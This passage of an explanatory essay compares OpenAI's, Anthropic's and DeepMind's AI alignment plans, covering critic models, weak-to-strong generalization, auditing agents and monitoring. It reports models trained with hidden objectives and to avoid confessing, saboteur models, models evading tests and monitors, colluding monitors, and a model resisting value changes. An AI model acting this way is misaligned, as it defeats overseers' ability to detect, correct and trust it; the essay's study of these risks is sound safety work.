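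So a person still has to judge an explanation, which is where Filan's objection started. But this judgement is easier, because the person only has to decide whether one known change made the work worse. That is simple when the change is a bug that crashes a program, but experts might disagree about whether a change to the design of an honesty test is a flaw.

OpenAI published its most realistic test of critics in mid-2024, after disbanding Leike's team. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes a model called CriticGPT. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the code, and the researchers used the rankings to train the critic. Because the contractors knew what the bug was, it was harder for a critique to rank highly just by sounding right. When the researchers left out the planted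 bugs, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better and the resulting critics were much worse, which is good evidence for Leike's method.

CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For mistakes ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred the model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

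The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem in an answer, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critic, second contractors gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The comparison favors the critic somewhat, since the contractors working with it reviewed only the answers it had flagged.

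CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones. Contractors working with the critic reported fewer false bugs than the critic alone and caught about as many real ones.

McAleese and colleagues warned that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. This is close to Filan's worry, because a model in training can learn to exploit a consistent mistake much more easily than a random one. The experiment could not show how serious this problem is, because training a new model with the critic's help would have been too expensive. The researchers instead assumed that better reviews would lead to a better model.

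### From easy problems to hard ones

Even with good critics, people can check only a small sample of what an automated researcher does. Leike originally planned to choose the sample at random, so that the unchecked work would be the same kind as the checked work. He did not want to rely on a model behaving well on new kinds of problems, because neural networks are unreliable on these and nobody understands why.

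By 2023 Leike was more interested in trying to understand how models generalize. OpenAI had started a team to study easy-to-hard generalization, with Collin Burns leading much of the work. In this approach, researchers train a model on problems people can check and rely on it to behave as well on problems they can't. The team counted a problem as easy if a small model could solve it, then tested how to make a large model more accurate on the easy and hard problems together.

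Leike had seen models generalize from their training both well and poorly. OpenAI trained InstructGPT almost entirely on English, but it also followed instructions in other languages, although when asked in German for a summary, it might write the summary in English. ChatGPT's refusals generalized less well. It refused direct requests for help with crimes but helped if users asked it to play a role. Leike did not know why in either case.

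If OpenAI could make generalization reliable, it would have a second way to train the automated researcher. It would train one model with scalable oversight and another with generalization, and test each with interpretability and the method used to train the other. The two models could then check each other's answers.

Disagreement between the two models would be useful because it would show that at least one is wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the models might start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same people's judgements. If each model had a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both were flawed would be 1% if the flaws were independent, but could be as high as 10% if the shared network or judgements caused them.

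In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied a related problem, which Anthropic later gave its automated researchers. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a far weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. Unlike in the easy-to-hard setting, the weaker model labelled hard problems as well as easy ones and made mistakes on both.

The score is also the same:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

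The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct labels. The score is 0.5 if the teacher gets 60% right, the student gets 75%, and the ceiling is 90%.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for making confident predictions, which made it less likely to copy labels that conflicted with its own predictions. This is encouraging, because GPT-4 could have just copied its teacher's mistakes. But results were particularly poor when the task was to train a reward model for ChatGPT. That is a serious problem for Leike's plan, because he hoped generalization would produce a reward model that works on hard tasks.

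Burns and colleagues also explained why the real problem may be harder. GPT-4 had read plenty of text by people who were good at these tasks, while a superintelligence will have read nothing by anyone at its own level. It will also have read a lot about how people think, so it may imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. But it also finds that the student still needs a good teacher, and that too much training on the teacher's labels makes it learn the teacher's errors. Anthropic's agents have since come close to the ceiling on a problem of this kind.

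### Looking inside the model

Leike's other main validation method was interpretability, which he called "neither necessary, nor sufficient". He thought there was a good chance of solving alignment by studying only how models behave, and he had no good explanation of how fully understanding their internals would, by itself, align a superintelligence. But he thought it would be crazy not to try interpretability, because researchers can record the activity of every neuron in a model exactly and change any value they like, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

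Training makes a network efficient but not easy to understand. One neuron usually plays a part in many concepts, and each concept is spread over many neurons. Even apparently clear cases need checking. For example, OpenAI had found a neuron that was active when a model read about Canada. To find out whether Canada was the cause, researchers would have to edit the text and see whether the neuron switched off, then try similar topics unrelated to Canada.

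Nobody could explain a whole model by hand, so OpenAI tried to automate the work. The researchers showed GPT-4 what made each neuron in GPT-2 active and had it write an explanation. They used language models to score the explanations. Leike admitted that most of the explanations were not very good, partly because single neurons are the wrong thing to explain. He liked the approach because it could be scaled up with more computing power. He would be really impressed if researchers discovered something new about a large reward model, such as a bad behavior that it encourages.

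### Training models to misbehave

The last part of the plan was to train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the other methods could detect them. Leike wanted to know how hard it is for a model to lie consistently enough to pass every check, and how much help it would need from the researchers to do so. He did not intend to repair these models.

This risks creating the kind of model everyone wants to avoid, so Leike would give the model a harmless aim, like getting a person to say a catchphrase or running a command that does nothing. He compared it to hiring someone to test a building's security and asking them only to get inside and shake your hand. He would not train a model to self-exfiltrate, because it might succeed.

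Anthropic has developed this idea the furthest. In 2025 it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. That was a good start, but people can do such an exercise only once, and four attempts are too few for a reliable success rate.

Researchers can restart an AI auditor from scratch as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that solved the same game 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas, but pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to solving it. A different agent, which tried many conversations in parallel, found seven of the ten behaviors that researchers had planted in other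 models, though a person had to read the conversations it flagged.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools much more widely. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. An auditing agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could make ten guesses about each model. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%.

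Interpretability tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. In one case, a tool pointed to programming-contest formats in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the agent failed to use this evidence and kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

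This fits Leike's view that interpretability may not be necessary, but it does not show that the tools are useless, since a more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence. The planted behaviors may also be easier to find than real ones, because the researchers added them through separate training, which tends to leave clear traces inside a model.

A test from January 2026 came closer to the situation Leike had in mind. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A researcher then had two hours to study the results, and identified all five models correctly.

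Without the researcher, the automated auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost the evidence when it summarized thousands of them. This is a problem for a plan in which AI does 99.9% of the work and people mostly read summaries.

Treutlein and colleagues had also not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, whereas Leike was most afraid of a model that lies consistently. Such a model may become harder to catch. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

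## Google DeepMind's plan in the 2025 interview

Leike's plan depended on training an honest model and on tests good enough to expose a dishonest one. Google DeepMind's plan uses similar training methods but also covers what to do if the model is misaligned anyway. Filan discussed it in episode 45 with Samuel Albanie, who, according to MATS's *Samuel Albanie* page, is a research scientist working on scalable oversight at DeepMind.

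Albanie and 29 co-authors wrote *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the paper discussed in the interview. It describes how DeepMind hopes to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without an incident serious enough to harm humanity as a whole. The AGI it considers would perform at the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

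According to the show notes (AXRP, 2025), Filan and Albanie spent half an hour of the 77-minute interview on the paper's assumptions and about 12 minutes on its defenses against misalignment. That division is sensible, because the assumptions determine which dangers the plan can ignore. The arguments that follow come from the paper, not from Albanie's remarks to Filan.

### What the plan assumes

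Shah and colleagues expect the current paradigm to continue, with developers adding computing power and data, using learning and search to turn them into abilities, and looking for more efficient algorithms. DeepMind therefore wants safety measures that fit the way laboratories already train models.

They also see no reason for AI to stop improving once it matches the best people. In chess, the best program is rated 3643 and the highest human rating ever is 2882, which implies that the program would win 98.8% of the time. People can't supervise systems that far beyond human ability without help from AI.

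Timelines are uncertain, but AGI by 2030 is plausible. DeepMind wants an "anytime" approach of measures it could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. This leaves out slower research that might give stronger guarantees, although Shah and colleagues think this is worth funding too.

The two remaining assumptions are that AI may accelerate its own development and that progress will be approximately continuous, meaning that general capabilities won't make large, sudden jumps as computing power and research effort increase. The continuity assumption lets DeepMind prepare for the next few generations of models, find out what goes wrong, and leave superintelligence for later.

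The plan assumes that AI progress is continuous relative to inputs such as research hours, not relative to time. Suppose an improvement takes a million hours of research. A human team might need several years, while a large enough group of AI agents might need a few weeks. Progress is equally smooth in both cases, but in the second the safety team has only weeks to react. Shah and colleagues answer that AI will have to speed up safety research as well. So in the fast case, continuity keeps the plan manageable only with something close to Leike's automated alignment researcher.

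The evidence for continuity is decent but not precise. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted scores on broad benchmarks with errors of up to 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold. An error that large could hide the difference between a model that sometimes completes a dangerous task and one that does so reliably. Shah and colleagues can accept some surprises, as long as they are rare, fairly small and limited to narrow skills.

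### Could progress run away?

To judge whether AI could set off runaway progress, Shah and colleagues use a simple model from economics:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the research effort that goes into improving it. λ measures how much extra effort helps, β measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as A rises, and θ is a constant. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, effort rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β).

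Whether progress speeds up or slows down then depends on the ratio r = λ/β. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With β set at 1 and r at 1.2, each doubling takes about an eighth less time. If the first takes a year, efficiency would become infinite in under eight years, so some physical limit would stop the growth first. If r is 0.83, each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the one before.

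The figure of 0.83 is an actual estimate from computer chess, where the data are best. Its standard error is 0.15, so a true value of 1 is quite possible. In other areas, including computer vision, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The model also overestimates the speed of progress by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by holding the amount of computing power fixed. Shah and colleagues conclude only that runaway progress is plausible enough to plan for, and the numbers support little more than that.

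### The assumption that could undo the plan

The plan is most vulnerable to a change of paradigm. Shah and colleagues admit that if another kind of AI replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and they would have to "fundamentally reconsider". Their examples are computer emulations of human minds and systems that barely use learning. If progress within the current paradigm merely stalled, much of DeepMind's safety research would lose its relevance, but most of the danger would also go away.

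Google DeepMind's paper "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" argues that a shift away from current methods of building AI is unlikely, since they keep working and companies have already spent heavily on the hardware and staff for them. The paper also raises a good counterargument, that the reward for finding a cheaper method grows if each new generation of models costs far more than the last.

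### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues group risks by who or what is at fault, because that largely determines the remedy:

- Misuse is when a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, for example a hacker attacking critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment is when the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, such as giving convincing answers it knows are false.
- Mistakes are harms the AI does not foresee. An agent running a power grid might overload a line without knowing that it needs maintenance.
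- Structural risks come from many people, organizations and AI systems interacting, so that fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The plan concentrates on misuse, where the user is the adversary, and misalignment, where the AI is the adversary. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and gradual release, to prevent most of the severe mistakes. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which one developer can't create.

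To address misuse, DeepMind tests whether a model has dangerous abilities. If it does, the company protects the weights from theft, limits access and has its own testers try to get around the safeguards. Shah and colleagues also want to use AI to strengthen society's defenses, for instance by fixing software vulnerabilities quickly. They acknowledge that a malicious user can switch to a less careful company's model, which limits what one developer's safeguards can achieve.

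The decision to set mistakes aside is harder to defend. It is fairly reasonable for a power grid, where engineers can run tests and see what breaks, but much less so for safety research done by AI, where, as Bowkis and colleagues argued, honest errors can be catastrophic and hard to catch.

### Training the model to be aligned

DeepMind's first line of defense begins with amplified oversight, its name for scalable oversight. It aims to judge an output as well as a person could if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to think. One method is debate, in which two copies of a model try to point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. If one copy slips in a subtle error, the other has an incentive to expose it.

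Debate has the same weakness as the critic models in Leike's plan, because a judge may prefer the more persuasive side even when it is wrong. Shah and colleagues accept that people may be consistently biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest modelling those biases and correcting for them. That seems worth trying, but it would require a reliable way to tell a bias from a correct judgement.

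It is also unclear how debate could oversee an agent. A debate about a finished answer has a natural end, but an agent may take thousands of actions, and stopping it for a debate before each one would make it useless. The debate could instead be held afterwards. This works reasonably well in training, where the developer can let the agent finish, have two models argue over what it did, and reward it accordingly. It is much less satisfactory after release, because a debate held the next day may reveal that the agent deleted a company's records but can't restore them. Debate is then mainly a form of auditing, and something faster has to prevent the damage.

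Even with good oversight on the training tasks, a model may behave badly in situations unlike those tasks. DeepMind's plan addresses this with robust training, which involves searching for situations where the model fails, judging its behavior there and training on them. An automated system can do the searching, and training can continue after release as new failures are found.

Leike hoped to understand why good behavior on easy problems carries over to hard ones. Robust training is more practical, since it widens the range of situations the model has seen. But if the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, a search for bad behavior will find none. Similarly, Shah and colleagues warn that training a model against its own monitor might teach it to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up. Leike wanted to keep his validation tests out of training for the same reason.

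### If the model is misaligned anyway

DeepMind's second line of defense is to treat the AI like an employee who might be working against the company. DeepMind would limit what the system can access and monitor what it does. A cheap monitor would check everything and pass suspicious or unclear cases to a more capable and expensive monitor, which could use amplified oversight.

This is an advantage over a plan that depends entirely on getting the training right. But the monitors are AI systems too, and a misaligned monitor might deliberately fail to report problems. Shah and colleagues say that any safety argument based on monitoring must hold even if monitors collude in this way.

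The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues warned in April 2025 that this argument "may stop applying soon", but METR's reviewers still relied mainly on it in October 2026. The warning was early, but the alternative arguments have not become strong enough to replace this one.

Containment, the second line of defense, also can't do everything that alignment can. Shah and colleagues expect that if superintelligence arrives, earlier AI systems will do much of the work of aligning it. An aligned model would try its best at this research. Close monitoring might keep a misaligned model from causing a catastrophe, but the model could still do the research poorly or sabotage it in ways that people struggle to detect, and the resulting successor might not be trustworthy.

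### How it compares with the other laboratories' plans

OpenAI's 2023 plan was aimed at superintelligence and included a four-year deadline and a pledge of computing power. DeepMind's paper is aimed at the next few generations of models and is presented as a research agenda, with no deadline or budget. This makes it more realistic but much harder to hold anyone to, because DeepMind can revise its approach without publicly missing a goal, as OpenAI could.

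The two plans also differ on automated researchers, mainly in the order of events. Leike wanted to build the automated researcher and have it solve the hardest problems, while DeepMind wants working defenses at every stage and expects AI to take over more of the work as it becomes able to. Shah and colleagues write that OpenAI focuses on automating alignment research, while they see automation as a way to go faster and not as the main aim. But they also say that AI will ultimately have to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety", which is close to Leike's 99%.

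The show notes also list *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by Samuel Bowman of Anthropic. Bowman divides the task into three periods. In the first, AI has not yet transformed the world. In the second, AI systems "do our homework" on safety. In the third, AI is broadly superhuman and the most important decisions have already been made. The first period's work includes aligning the early systems well enough to be useful and making sure they can do little harm if alignment fails. Bowman's plan combines Leike's hand-over with DeepMind's two lines of defense.

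Introducing a later interview with Ajeya Cotra, Wiblin wrote that "every major AI company has the same safety plan", which is to use AI to make AI safe. This slightly understates DeepMind's second line of defense, but all three plans do eventually rely on that approach.

### DeepMind since the interview

Rohin Shah, the paper's first author and the head of AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, defended the approach in an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025. He expected to notice problems in advance, because researchers can already work on overseeing superhuman systems and on interpretability. But he saw some risk at the point where AI first becomes able to take over, since an AI that had behaved well until then might stop. In the transcript, reposted as *rohin shah on agi safety*, he said his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead.

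Shah was also less alarmed than many by an Anthropic experiment in which a model tried to keep its values when its developers wanted to change them. He thought its training had arguably taught it to do this. That may well explain the behavior, but a model that had learned slightly wrong values would resist correction for the same reason.

A short planning horizon is reasonable if the gap between the first automated research and a full intelligence explosion lasts years, as Shah expects, and not months. DeepMind's leaders have since given different impressions of how close such an explosion is. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had described the present as the "foothills of the singularity" and was handing over day-to-day control of the laboratory.

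In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that DeepMind had found no significant acceleration in its own progress. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's guidance or contribution. At the end of November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the laboratory, thought AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

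Both statements could be true. AI may be contributing a lot while new improvements get harder to find, which would keep the overall pace about the same. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements. But DeepMind's plan depends on recognizing acceleration early enough to respond, and it isn't reassuring that the company gave such different accounts within two months.

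Responding will also take leadership and money, which a research agenda cannot guarantee. Alex Turner, a core contributor to the paper, has left DeepMind over Google's military contracts. He told Axios that Hassabis lacked a consistent presence inside the company (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026). This is one former employee's view, and Hassabis had released an AI safety framework the week before.
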